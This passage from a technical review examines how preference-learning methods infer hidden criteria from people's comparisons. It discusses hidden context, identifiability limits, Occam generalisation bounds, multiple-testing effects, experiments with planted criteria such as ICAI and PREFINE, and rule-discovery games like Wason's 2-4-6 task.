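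Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed a broader version of this problem. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the data the model receives. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Low-income students then lose information they need to pay for college, while the majority gains only a little convenience. The hidden context here is each customer's income, but it could also be the day of the week, an annotator's instructions or a passing error of judgement.

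They proved that standard preference learning, applied to such data, orders the options by their *Borda count*, which here means an option's average probability of winning against the other options. This happens because fitting a Bradley–Terry model adjusts the utilities until each option's predicted win rate matches its observed one. Against a fixed pool, a higher utility always means a higher predicted win rate, so the option that won more often gets the higher utility.

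The order of two options can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for a count of 0.7, so the fitted model puts B first. Without C, A comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted order matches the order of average utilities if the hidden context acts as random noise that is independent of the option and has the same well-behaved distribution for each. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because income affects opinions of one kind of content far more than others. They also showed that, in general, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to recover the order of the averages. They point out that voters under a Borda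 count can gain by misreporting their preferences.

The Borda count usually gives less weight to extreme utilities than the average does. As Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, this hurts a minority with an urgent need but also limits the influence of a few people with extreme demands. The choice between the two rules is an ethical one, and a method that pools comparisons makes it implicitly.

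The same work includes an experiment on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not indicate which standard applied. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25% for one trained on both.

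Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that some unseen factor affects the answer's utility. In one version, the visible features accounted for 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. Another version judged each answer by a pessimistic value from its range, which cut the jailbreak figure to 13% with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method detects that people or standards disagree, but it doesn't identify the hidden factor or recover how strongly each group feels, since the input is still a set of comparisons.

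Written descriptions have the same problem. Under ICAI's net score, a principle that suits the 60% does well however poorly it fits the others. A single person's rankings can produce the same effect. If someone wants short answers at work and long ones at home, and the dataset doesn't record where they were, no description based on it can state the rule. A proposer can write "when the question is simple" only because the dataset includes the question. A person's criterion may also change while they judge.

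### Choices don't separate values from mistakes

All of the limits so far would apply even to a person whose only mistakes were random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can work out a person's values and mistakes together. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

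Suppose a person always picks the shorter of two answers. They may value brevity and choose well, value length and always choose the option they like less, or value nothing and pick the shorter answer out of habit. All three accounts predict the same choices. Any reward function fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly what the person did. More data cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

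Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward function together yield the behaviour in one short operation, applying p to R. So no pair can have a much shorter program than the behaviour itself.
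2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behaviour into a useless pair, such as "do exactly this" combined with a reward of zero. Such pairs are therefore among the simplest.
3. A pair that people would accept as reasonable has to record which tendencies are mistakes and how large they are. Irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, for example, and apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. This extra detail makes the reasonable pair longer.

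They also show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't determine even whether the person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the explanation only a few instructions longer.

The third step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. If people really do pursue goals by means of a flawed planner, a reasonable pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce their behaviour. Critics can add that the argument seems to apply equally to physics, where one could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, yet physicists still trust simple laws. A defender can answer that physicists test their laws by prediction, whereas rival accounts of someone's values agree on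 every choice the person will ever make.

The argument about signs is harder to dismiss. Suppose the reversal takes five extra bits to describe. If each bit halves the prior probability, the prior favours the original pair by 32 to 1. That is some evidence, but the ratio stays the same however many choices the person makes, and the number of extra bits depends on the programming language.

Information other than choices can help distinguish between criteria that fit the choices equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Her call is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would show whether she calculated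 the odds or studied Bob, and therefore which goal she had.

The usual reply is to add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a value or a mistake and no observation can supply them. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model also includes one, that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out someone who values long answers but always picks short ones. The model does not allow for systematic mistakes, so if someone wants accuracy but can't spot errors and trusts a confident tone, it will represent them as valuing confidence.

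Other proposals replace this assumption with a different one:

- *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns how rewards lead to behaviour from cases in which the rewards are known. This should work as far as people make the same kinds of mistakes in new cases.
- Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that the person starts out choosing badly and improves. They prove guarantees for some settings and show that none is possible in others.
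- *Human irrationality* (2021) points out that a known bias can even help. In its example, a rational agent keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its path reveals nothing. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, concludes that choices reveal the values behind them in fine detail if the utility model is rich enough. This more hopeful claim is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the utility model supplies the assumptions that the choices alone don't provide.

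A language model probably brings assumptions of this kind from its training text, in which people constantly explain one another's behaviour. When a person picks the shorter answer, a proposer writes "select the more concise answer" rather than suggesting that the person loves long answers and chooses badly. This inference is usually sensible, but the comparisons can't confirm it, and it would be wrong in the case of the confident tone.

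### A short description needs fewer comparisons

Simplicity helps more when the goal is only to predict choices. If a description reproduces all m comparisons, the *Occam bound* limits how often it can be wrong on new ones.

Before looking at the data, give each possible description h a prior probability P(h), so that the probabilities sum to at most 1. Now take a description whose true error rate is greater than ε. Its chance of getting m independent comparisons right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Set a separate limit for each description:

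ε(h) = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

With this value, e^(−εm) equals P(h) × δ, so a particular h whose error exceeds its limit fits all the data with probability at most P(h) × δ. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all descriptions. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every description that fits all m comparisons has an error rate no greater than its own limit.

A 30-bit description has P(h) = 2^(−30), so ln(1/P(h)) is 20.8. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is 3.0. Keeping the error below 10% therefore takes (20.8 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 238 comparisons. Each further bit of description adds about seven comparisons, and halving the permitted error doubles the total.

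People are inconsistent, so a perfect fit is rare. When a description makes some mistakes, a standard version of the bound limits the gap between its error on the data and its true error to

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The same 30-bit description now needs about 1,190 comparisons to keep the gap below ten percentage points. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) builds on a related result by Blum and Langford, in which the description's length also controls the gap.

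Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used a language model to supply the prior. They set P(h) to the probability that LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, gives to the words of a prompt. Their prompts told an image classifier what to look for. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the bound on test error was 32% and the actual error was 26%. The bounds were loose with little data. On a simpler dataset with 20 images per class, the bound was 63% and the actual error was 14%.

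Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, worked with 150 to 300 examples, closer to the size of many preference datasets. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech. Their best bound on the error was 47%, for a prompt whose test error was 11%. Like the figures of Akinwande and colleagues, this suggests that the bound describes a worst case and that short descriptions often have much lower error.

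A loop for inferring criteria can easily break the guarantee's conditions. The prior P(h) must come from a model that hasn't seen the comparisons used to test the description. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that the search itself is unrestricted, so a proposer may read the data and try thousands of sentences. But the probability it gives a sentence after reading those comparisons can't serve as P(h). Akinwande and colleagues warn that the bound may also fail if the underlying model saw the data during training, which is a real possibility with public datasets. The executor must also be fixed in advance, since a different one can make different choices from the same description.

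The comparisons must also be independent and come from the same source as the future ones. The 45 comparisons in one ranking of ten are not independent, so they can't count as 45 of the 238. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a more refined bound to models that act as judges and makes the same assumption. Data with a confound can still meet this assumption. If the short answers in a source are always the accurate ones, the bound correctly implies that "select the shorter answer" will make few errors there, even for a person who wants accuracy. The same description could fail every time on a source full of short, wrong answers.

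### What counts as short depends on the language

The bound favors short descriptions, but a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

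The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this makes it more complicated than "green" only for someone who starts with the words "green" and "blue". Goodman showed this by adding "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards.

The same can happen with a criterion. Take the rule "select the shorter answer before 2030 and the longer answer from then on". It fits any set of choices made so far as well as "select the shorter answer" does. It takes more words in English, but another language could have one word for it and need a long phrase for "shorter". The mathematics gives no reason to prefer English. Armstrong and Mindermann note that switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that this amount can be arbitrarily large. And according to *Deep Learning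 is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), bounds of this kind hold for any prior, even one unrelated to how the true rule arose.

When a language model supplies the prior, it replaces the description language, and its context changes the description lengths. Madras and colleagues measured the length of the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" with and without context. Without context, the model gave the prompt a probability corresponding to 57 bits. After a sentence saying that the task was to detect hate speech, the same prompt took 39 bits. By the Occam bound for a perfect fit, 10% error would take 426 examples in the first case and 300 in the second.

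In practice this favours criteria that people often put into words. A model trained on English gives "Select the more polite answer" a relatively high probability, which helps if the person wants politeness. A criterion for which English has no ready phrase gets a lower probability, so it needs more comparisons for the same guarantee. If the proposer draws its guesses from a similar distribution, it is also less likely to suggest that criterion.

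### The best of many worthless principles looks good

A method that tests hundreds of principles will find some that fit by luck. Consider a worthless principle that is right half the time. On 65 comparisons it gets 32.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of √65/2, or 4.03. The best of 400 independent values from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.97 standard deviations above the mean. So the best of 400 worthless principles gets about

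32.5 + 2.97 × 4.03 ≈ 44.5

comparisons right, which is 68%. A single worthless principle would have only about a 1-in-300 chance of getting 44 or more.

These numbers resemble those in real experiments. ICAI's 10% coverage threshold comes to 65 of AlpacaEval's 648 comparisons, and the run by Clifford and colleagues began with 400 candidate principles, which clustering reduced to 100. If all 100 were worthless, the best would still score about 66% on 65 comparisons. The actual figure would be somewhat lower, because real candidates overlap in meaning and so aren't 100 independent attempts. More comparisons would lower it further. If all 400 candidates were worthless and applied to all 648 comparisons, the best would score only about 56%.

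Of the two AlpacaEval principles described earlier, the one about numbered lists was right on 73% of about 78 pairs. If 400 worthless principles were tested on that many pairs, the chance that even one would do as well would be below 2%. The principle about overly long answers was right on 52% of about 520 pairs. A single worthless principle, not selected from many, would do as well about one time in six, so this principle's net score is weak evidence that anyone wanted long answers.

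The bound for imperfect descriptions includes a correction for selecting among candidates. If a researcher writes 400 principles before seeing the data and gives each a prior of 1/400, a principle must score above 76% on 65 comparisons before we can conclude with 95% confidence that it is better than a coin toss. If the proposer writes the principles after reading the same comparisons, 1/400 is no longer a valid prior, and the correction should be larger.

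The penalty is unnecessary when a principle is tested on comparisons that played no part in choosing it. A worthless principle that scored 68% during selection will score about 50% on these held-out comparisons, and studies that report both training and held-out accuracy measure this drop. This holds only if nobody uses the held-out comparisons to choose between candidates. If a researcher tests 20 worthless constitutions on the same 65 held-out comparisons and reports the best, it will score about 62%.

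## Experiments with a criterion planted by the researchers

Researchers can choose the criterion themselves to test whether a description names the true criterion in addition to predicting the choices. They write a rule, such as "prefer cats over dogs", produce pairs of texts, and mark the winner of each pair by that rule. They then give the method the marked pairs without the rule. The hidden rule is called a *planted criterion*.

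### Cats, colours and ice cream

Findeis and colleagues tested ICAI on three small datasets, each built from three principles with ten pairs of texts per principle. The "orthogonal" set used preferences on which they expected language models to have no strong view: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The "aligned" set favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, as chatbots already do. The "unaligned" set contained the same pairs with every choice reversed, so that the false, useless or rude answer was preferred.

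GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, wrote the texts, proposed the principles, tested them and made the final choices. For the pet pairs, it wrote one funny story about a person with a cat and another about a person with a dog, and the researchers then removed the mention of the animal from the recorded instruction.

The researchers ran the algorithm six times on each set, and each run produced a constitution of five principles. For comparison, they used a *default judge*, a language model that picks the better option with no description to guide it. They also ran the algorithm without testing and filtering, as they did on AlpacaEval. The table gives the average share of planted choices that each method reproduced.

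| Dataset | Default judge | Constitution | Constitution without testing and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 38% | 87% | 52% |
| Aligned | 100% | 92% | 69% |
| Unaligned | 0% | 84% | 31% |

The constitution improved accuracy a lot where the model's own preferences didn't help predict the rankings, and slightly reduced it where they already predicted the rankings perfectly. Most of the benefit disappeared without testing and filtering. Keeping duplicates lowered accuracy on the orthogonal set to 80% and hardly changed it on the other two.

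Filtering works well here partly because the data are clean. A principle favouring cats applies to ten pairs and is right on all of them, so its net score is 10. A principle favouring dogs scores −10, and one about an irrelevant feature usually scores near zero. Principles extracted from real preference data, such as the one about numbered lists, are much harder to tell apart.

Findeis and colleagues tested each constitution on the same 30 pairs that had produced it, so the accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. They present the experiment as a proof of concept. PairRM, a small reward model, scored 100% on all three sets after training on those pairs, and the researchers warn that this score probably overstates how well the model would do on new pairs. The same caution applies to the constitutions' scores, although five short sentences can hold less information about particular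 pairs than a neural network can.

Missing an entire rule also lowers accuracy surprisingly little. A constitution with only two of the three planted rules determines the choice in 20 pairs and leaves 10 to guesswork, so it should reproduce about 25 of the 30 choices, or 83%. The averages of 87% and 84% are barely higher. In the trials that led the researchers to choose five principles, accuracy was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three principles would have been enough if the algorithm had found each rule exactly once, but it evidently needed extra ones.

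### Reading the recovered lists

The constitutions themselves are better evidence of what the algorithm found. The highest-scoring one for the orthogonal set favours "a cat instead of a dog" and lemon ice cream, which closely matches two of the planted rules. But two of its five principles favour blue, although the stated rule was green over blue.

This is probably an error in the paper's statement of the rule. The highest-scoring constitution favours blue and reproduced 29 of the 30 choices. If green had won the ten colour pairs, that constitution would have got them all wrong and reproduced at most 20. The middle-scoring constitution also favours blue, and even the worst of the six runs reproduced 22. The recorded choices therefore probably favoured blue, as the algorithm inferred.

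The other two sets contain confounds. All ten pairs about truthfulness ask for the capital of the United States, and the false answers give reasons why it is Paris. "Select the truthful answer" and "select the answer with the right capital" predict the same choices, so nothing in the data favours the general rule over the narrow one. One principle in the best unaligned constitution is in fact narrow and favours "incorrect details about the US capital". The pairs about helpfulness have a similar problem because they all ask for a place to visit in the UK. The helpful answer names one, while the useless answer praises travel in general. Researchers would need pairs on many subjects to plant truthfulness or helpfulness properly.

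The unaligned set also shows that a constitution can predict choices without naming every rule behind them. Its middle-scoring constitution favours answers that are unenthusiastic, casual and reluctant to help, but none of its principles mentions false statements. A model prompted with it may still choose the false answers. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such principles can bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses the model's usual choices even on pairs that the principles don't cover. The instruction "select the worse answer" might have been enough, since reversing every choice of the default judge gave 100% accuracy on this set. A high score therefore doesn't show that the algorithm found three separate rules.

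The algorithm also had a hint, because one of its two standard prompts told the proposer that the selection aimed to find bad samples and asked for rules that favour bad traits. When the researchers used only a neutral prompt, accuracy on the unaligned set fell from 84% to 63% and varied widely between runs, while accuracy on the other two sets fell by less than five points. GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have had trouble proposing a criterion opposed to its own preferences unless the prompt raised the possibility. A real person's criterion might be unusual in a way that the prompt's writer did not anticipate.

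### A revised algorithm with held-out pairs

In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) tested planted principles on held-out comparisons and tried to improve the algorithm. In their trial runs, the proposer often wrote principles that fit only one comparison, such as a principle about the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

The first revision prompts the proposer for more general principles and replaces the random draw from each cluster with the principle closest to the cluster's centre. The second revision also changes the proposer's input. Embedding models represent how the winner and loser of each comparison differ in content, style and sentiment. The program groups comparisons with similar differences and shows the proposer three of them at once, in the hope that one principle explains all three. On the planted data, at least two of the three comparisons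 in each of the top five triplets came from the same principle.

Henneking and Beger used three datasets:

- **Synthetic.** They took five principles from the original Constitutional AI work and 150 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They kept the losing answer in each pair and had GPT-4o rewrite it to follow one of the principles. The rewritten answer became the winner. They used 100 pairs to extract a constitution and 50 to test it.
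- **Semi-synthetic.** They drew pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, and kept those whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. This makes the preferences clearer, but nobody planted a criterion.
- **Realistic.** They used ordinary harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. This set and the semi-synthetic one each had 1,000 pairs for extraction and 500 for testing.

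As a control, they also gave the model an irrelevant constitution based on the rules about pets, colours and ice cream.

| Constitution | Synthetic | Semi-synthetic | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ICAI | 92.00% | 71.20% | 60.65% |
| First revision | 94.00% | 73.80% | 60.55% |
| Second revision | 93.00% | 76.20% | 60.75% |
| Irrelevant rules | 62.50% | 46.95% | 56.60% |

The gains on the synthetic set are too small to mean much. The set has 50 test pairs, so two percentage points is one pair. The second revision's five-point gain on the semi-synthetic set is 25 pairs out of 500, which is harder to attribute to chance. Neither revision made a meaningful difference on the realistic set.

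With a control constitution of irrelevant rules about cats and ice cream in its prompt, the model still chose the planted winner in 62.5% of the synthetic cases. Henneking and Beger suspect that it was reluctant to pick a harmful answer even though they had told it to consider only the rules. On the realistic set, the extracted constitutions beat the control by only about four points. That set is difficult because the two answers often differ only subtly, and Henneking and Beger note that even people struggle to guess the winner when the labels are hidden. The three sets also differ in subject and size, so the drop from about 92% to 61% doesn't measure the effect of planting alone.

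They also checked whether the constitutions contained the planted principles. A language model matched each extracted principle to a planted one and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. The average rating was 5.0 for the original algorithm, 5.0 for the first revision and 5.4 for the second. The first revision had the highest accuracy on the synthetic set, but by this measure it was no better than the original at recovering the planted principles.

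But the measure is poor, because the planted constitution scored only 5.8 when the researchers compared it with itself. They treat 5.8 as the practical maximum, but a model that doesn't score two identical lists as identical can't reliably detect a difference of 0.4 between two other lists. It did separate related principles from irrelevant ones, which scored 2.2.

In a further test on UltraFeedback, Henneking and Beger showed the proposer the ratings of both answers. Accuracy for the first revision rose from 73.8% to 76.8%, which suggests that knowing how strong a preference is can help a model put it into words.

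### Preferences planted in tool calls

PREFINE, described earlier, infers preferences from tool calls instead of rankings. A tool call is a command that an assistant sends to another program, for instance to book a flight in economy class. The record of these calls contains the option the user chose, but usually not the alternatives.

To test PREFINE, *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* built 459 user histories of about 15 sessions each from existing dialogue collections. The researchers assembled the histories around five known preferences: for low cost, for high cost, for a particular celebrity, for saving energy and for doing things alone. A user who prefers low cost might book a cheap restaurant, visit a free attraction and rent a compact car. When this user asks for a flight without naming a class, the assistant should choose economy. Many histories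 also contain choices that go against the preference, but these never outnumber the choices that support it.

PREFINE keeps one written hypothesis about the user. After each session, a language model proposes an update, and a verifier, the same model under a different prompt, compares the update with the whole record so far. The verifier has no access to the planted preference. It checks whether the evidence supports the hypothesis and whether the hypothesis is general enough, can guide a decision and is consistent over time. If any check fails, the verifier explains the problem and the model rewrites the hypothesis, up to five times.

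In one published example, the user first looks for films with a rating of 6. The model proposes that the user prefers moderately rated films, and the verifier rejects this as too specific and poorly supported. It also rejects a preference for "accessible movie content". It then accepts the hypothesis that the user settles for modest options over the best ones, even though the only evidence is still that single film search. After later sessions with a compact car, a cheap restaurant and a one-star hotel, the hypothesis becomes that the user is budget-conscious, and the assistant correctly chooses an economy flight.

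Most rejections in the hand-checked sample were for too little evidence or too much specificity, as in this example. Henneking and Beger saw similar faults in ICAI's candidates. Such faults are likely whenever a model explains the latest example instead of the whole record.

The verifier proved essential. The researchers scored the assistant's tool calls with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong values and missing ones. These are the average scores of three small models on requests that gave no other details:

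| Information given to the assistant | F1 |
|---|---|
| The user's full history | 29.7 |
| A hypothesis with no checking or rewriting | 21.5 |
| A hypothesis rewritten five times without a verifier | 13.4 |
| A hypothesis rewritten up to five times with a verifier | 57.9 |

Rewriting by itself made the hypotheses less useful, perhaps because the model had no way to tell an improvement from a further mistake.

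The hypotheses worked much better for familiar decisions than for new ones. Across five models, including GPT-5, PREFINE averaged 77.6 on these requests when the right value had appeared several times in the history, 71.7 when it had appeared once, and 32.3 when it had never appeared. That last score was higher than the models' 17.5 with the full history, but it is low for the case where a general description is most needed.

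The researchers also read all 459 final hypotheses. They judged that 380 (83%) captured at least one of the user's planted preferences and that the other 79 (17%) contradicted those preferences. The verifier had accepted all 79. On requests with no other details, the assistant scored 62.9 with the correct hypotheses and 52.1 with the contradictory ones. When the request included other details, the gap was only 3.5 points. Some of the test requests didn't depend on the planted preferences, which may explain part of this. Even so, someone who saw only a score in the fifties would have little reason to suspect that the hypothesis was wrong.

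### Edits and writing samples

Other studies plant a preference about writing. CIPHER, the method in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), infers what a user wants from the changes they make to an assistant's drafts. An edit can be more informative than a choice between two drafts because it shows which passage the user disliked and supplies a replacement. CIPHER did better than the alternatives on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, and the researchers left tests with people to future work.

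PROSE, from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), infers preferences from samples of a user's writing. Its evaluation separately measures how similar the inferred preference is to the true one and how well newly written text complies with the preference.

When the researchers combined PROSE with in-context learning, which puts examples in the model's prompt, compliance rose but similarity fell. For summaries, compliance rose from 1.15 to 1.46 and similarity fell from 1.98 to 1.77. For emails, compliance rose from 1.55 to 1.67 and similarity fell from 1.83 to 1.64. The examples apparently helped the model write what the user wanted but didn't help it describe those preferences. However, they also made the preference text about 14 times as long, and similarity may have fallen simply because of the extra material.

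### How planted criteria differ from real ones

Researchers usually write a planted criterion as a sentence, so they know that a short, correct description exists. A person's criterion may have no such description, or only one that a language model is unlikely to propose. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoided part of this problem by simulating 50 participants, each with a set of numerical weights instead of a written rule, who made some inconsistent choices. This is probably closer to how people choose, but it leaves no original sentence to compare a description with.

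In most of these experiments, the planted rules also never conflict. Ice cream doesn't come up in the pet stories in Findeis and colleagues' datasets, so the rules don't conflict there. Henneking and Beger likewise built each synthetic pair from one principle. An experiment without pairs on which rules conflict can't test whether a method recovers the person's priorities or whether the executor applies them correctly.

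The simulated choices are also unusually consistent. In the small datasets, the planted rule determines every winner, with no careless answers. In the tool-call histories, the main preference stays the same across all sessions, and the researchers leave preferences that shift over time for later work.

Using language models both to create the data and to infer the criterion may also make the task easier. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the rude answers for Findeis and colleagues and also proposed the principles, so the same learned concept of rudeness could inform both steps. GPT-4's edits to a text may similarly be easy for other language models to interpret. None of these experiments measured how much this helps. Researchers could test it by having people write the texts and apply the planted rule, then comparing the results with those from a simulated user.

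For these reasons, success with a planted criterion is weaker evidence than failure. A method that can't find a preference for cats in ten clean examples is unlikely to infer a real person's criterion, which may be too difficult even for methods that pass this test. Researchers could easily make the tests harder by planting a conditional rule, such as "prefer the shorter answer unless the user asks for instructions", including pairs in which two rules conflict, and reversing one choice in ten to imitate human inconsistency.

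## Rule-discovery games and how models test their guesses

In the planted-criterion experiments, the researchers chose both the rule and the examples, so ICAI never had to decide which pair of pet stories to see next. A rule-discovery game also has a planted rule, but the player proposes the examples and learns whether each one fits. A preference loop that can ask a person to judge new comparisons needs the same skill, because it has to find a comparison that would expose a wrong guess.

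In these games, the player gets a yes or no about whether an example obeys a rule, not a ranking of better and worse options, and the rule doesn't express anybody's values. The results are therefore evidence about how models search for a hidden rule, but they can't show how well a model understands what people want.

### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known rule-discovery game in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, learned that they fit a hidden rule, and tried to discover it by proposing other triples. An experimenter answered yes or no to each. The rule was "any increasing sequence", but the example suggests something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". Someone with that guess tends to try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Every triple that fits the guess gets a yes, because it is also increasing. Trying 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the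 guess, would also get a yes and show that the guess is too narrow.

Psychologists call the habit of looking for supporting evidence *confirmation bias*. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 6 of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule at their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. The six proposed an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the other participants.

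### When positive tests are sensible

A *positive test* is a case that should get a yes if the guess is right, and a *negative test* is a case that should get a no. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and his co-author Ha showed that positive testing is not a mistake in itself. Whether it can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out the cases, which look like this when the rule is "any increasing sequence":

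| The guess is | Example of such a guess | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Even numbers that go up by two | Negative tests only |
| Too broad | Any three numbers | Positive tests only |
| Partly right | Any three even numbers | Both kinds |

In Wason's task, the hidden rule is "increasing numbers." A player who guesses "any three numbers" should keep proposing triples that fit the guess, because one of them, such as 6, 4, 2, will eventually get a no. But Wason's example, 2, 4, 6, led people to guesses narrower than the rule, such as "even numbers increasing by two." Every triple that fits such a guess also fits the rule, so this strategy can't reveal the mistake.

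Positive tests are also efficient when the rule and the guess each cover few of the possible cases. Suppose each covers 1 in 100 cases, and half of the cases that fit the guess also fit the rule. A random case that fits the guess has a 50% chance of getting an unexpected no. A random case that doesn't fit has only about a 0.5% chance of getting an unexpected yes, so a player who relied on negative tests would usually need many of them to find out that the guess was wrong.

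### The same mistake with preferences

The three rows have direct counterparts among conditional principles. Suppose a person always prefers the shorter answer, and a loop has written "select the shorter answer when the question is simple". This principle is too narrow, but pairs about simple questions will always confirm it, and only a pair about a hard question can reveal the error. If the person instead wants brevity only for simple questions and the loop has written "select the shorter answer", the principle is too broad, and applying it to many kinds of question will reveal the error.

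A subtler version arises when a model writes its own test pairs. Suppose a person cares about accuracy and not length, but the model's guess is that they prefer shorter answers. To test this, the model writes two answers about resetting a router. The short one is clear and correct, but the long one rambles and gets a step wrong because the model wrote it to fit the guess that long answers are worse. The person picks the short answer for its accuracy, and the model counts the choice as support for its guess, as it would for all of twenty pairs written this way.

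Unlike a narrow guess in Wason's game, "shorter is better" predicts a winner for every pair of answers that differ in length, so any of those twenty pairs could have refuted it. None did, because the model had put the mistake in the longer answer each time, which confounded length with correctness. A pair with the mistake in the short answer would have revealed the problem, since the person would then have picked the long one. A method that works only from recorded choices can search the data for such a pair.

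People's choices are also less reliable than the answers in these games. In a game with correct feedback, one unexpected answer refutes a guess, but in a preference loop it may only be the person's mistake. Most games also have a single all-or-nothing rule, whereas a person usually weighs several considerations. A game normally confirms a correct solution, but nobody can confirm a person's hidden criterion with certainty. Only the evidence about choosing tests, applying a rule consistently and deciding when to stop carries over to preference loops.

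### Good rules, badly applied

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models, examined rule discovery without letting the model choose its tests. GPT-4 received a fixed set of examples and proposed up to five rules. A program applied each rule to the examples and selected the rule that fitted the most examples. GPT-4 then saw the examples on which that rule had failed and proposed improved versions, for up to three rounds in total.

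In the four kinds of puzzle, GPT-4 had to work out which objects switch on a machine, translate commands in an invented language, find the operation that changes one list of numbers into another, or do the same for small coloured grids. The table shows the share of puzzles on which each method got every new example right.

| Method | Machine | Commands | Lists | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly, with no stated rule | 28% | 0% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
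| GPT-4 proposes and refines rules, and a program applies them | 59% | 85% | 61.2% | 14.6% |

On the commands, GPT-4's direct answers were right for 62% of individual examples but never for a whole puzzle. A model can therefore score fairly well on average without finding a rule that works for every example in a puzzle. On the grids, stating a rule hardly helped, and direct answers were right for 33% of individual examples, compared with 19% when the model stated a rule.

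"Puzzling" in the title refers to GPT-4's difficulty applying its own rules. On the commands, it could write a correct grammar and then fail to follow it, and the share of fully solved puzzles fell from over 80% to almost zero when it had to apply the rules itself. Performance also dropped on the other three tasks.

A preference loop usually can't avoid this weakness by using a program, because no simple program can tell which of two answers is more polite. A language model has to be the annotator and often the executor too. Judging politeness is probably much easier than applying a recursive grammar, but a long principle with several exceptions may cause similar errors. Low reconstruction accuracy can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the model applied a good description badly.

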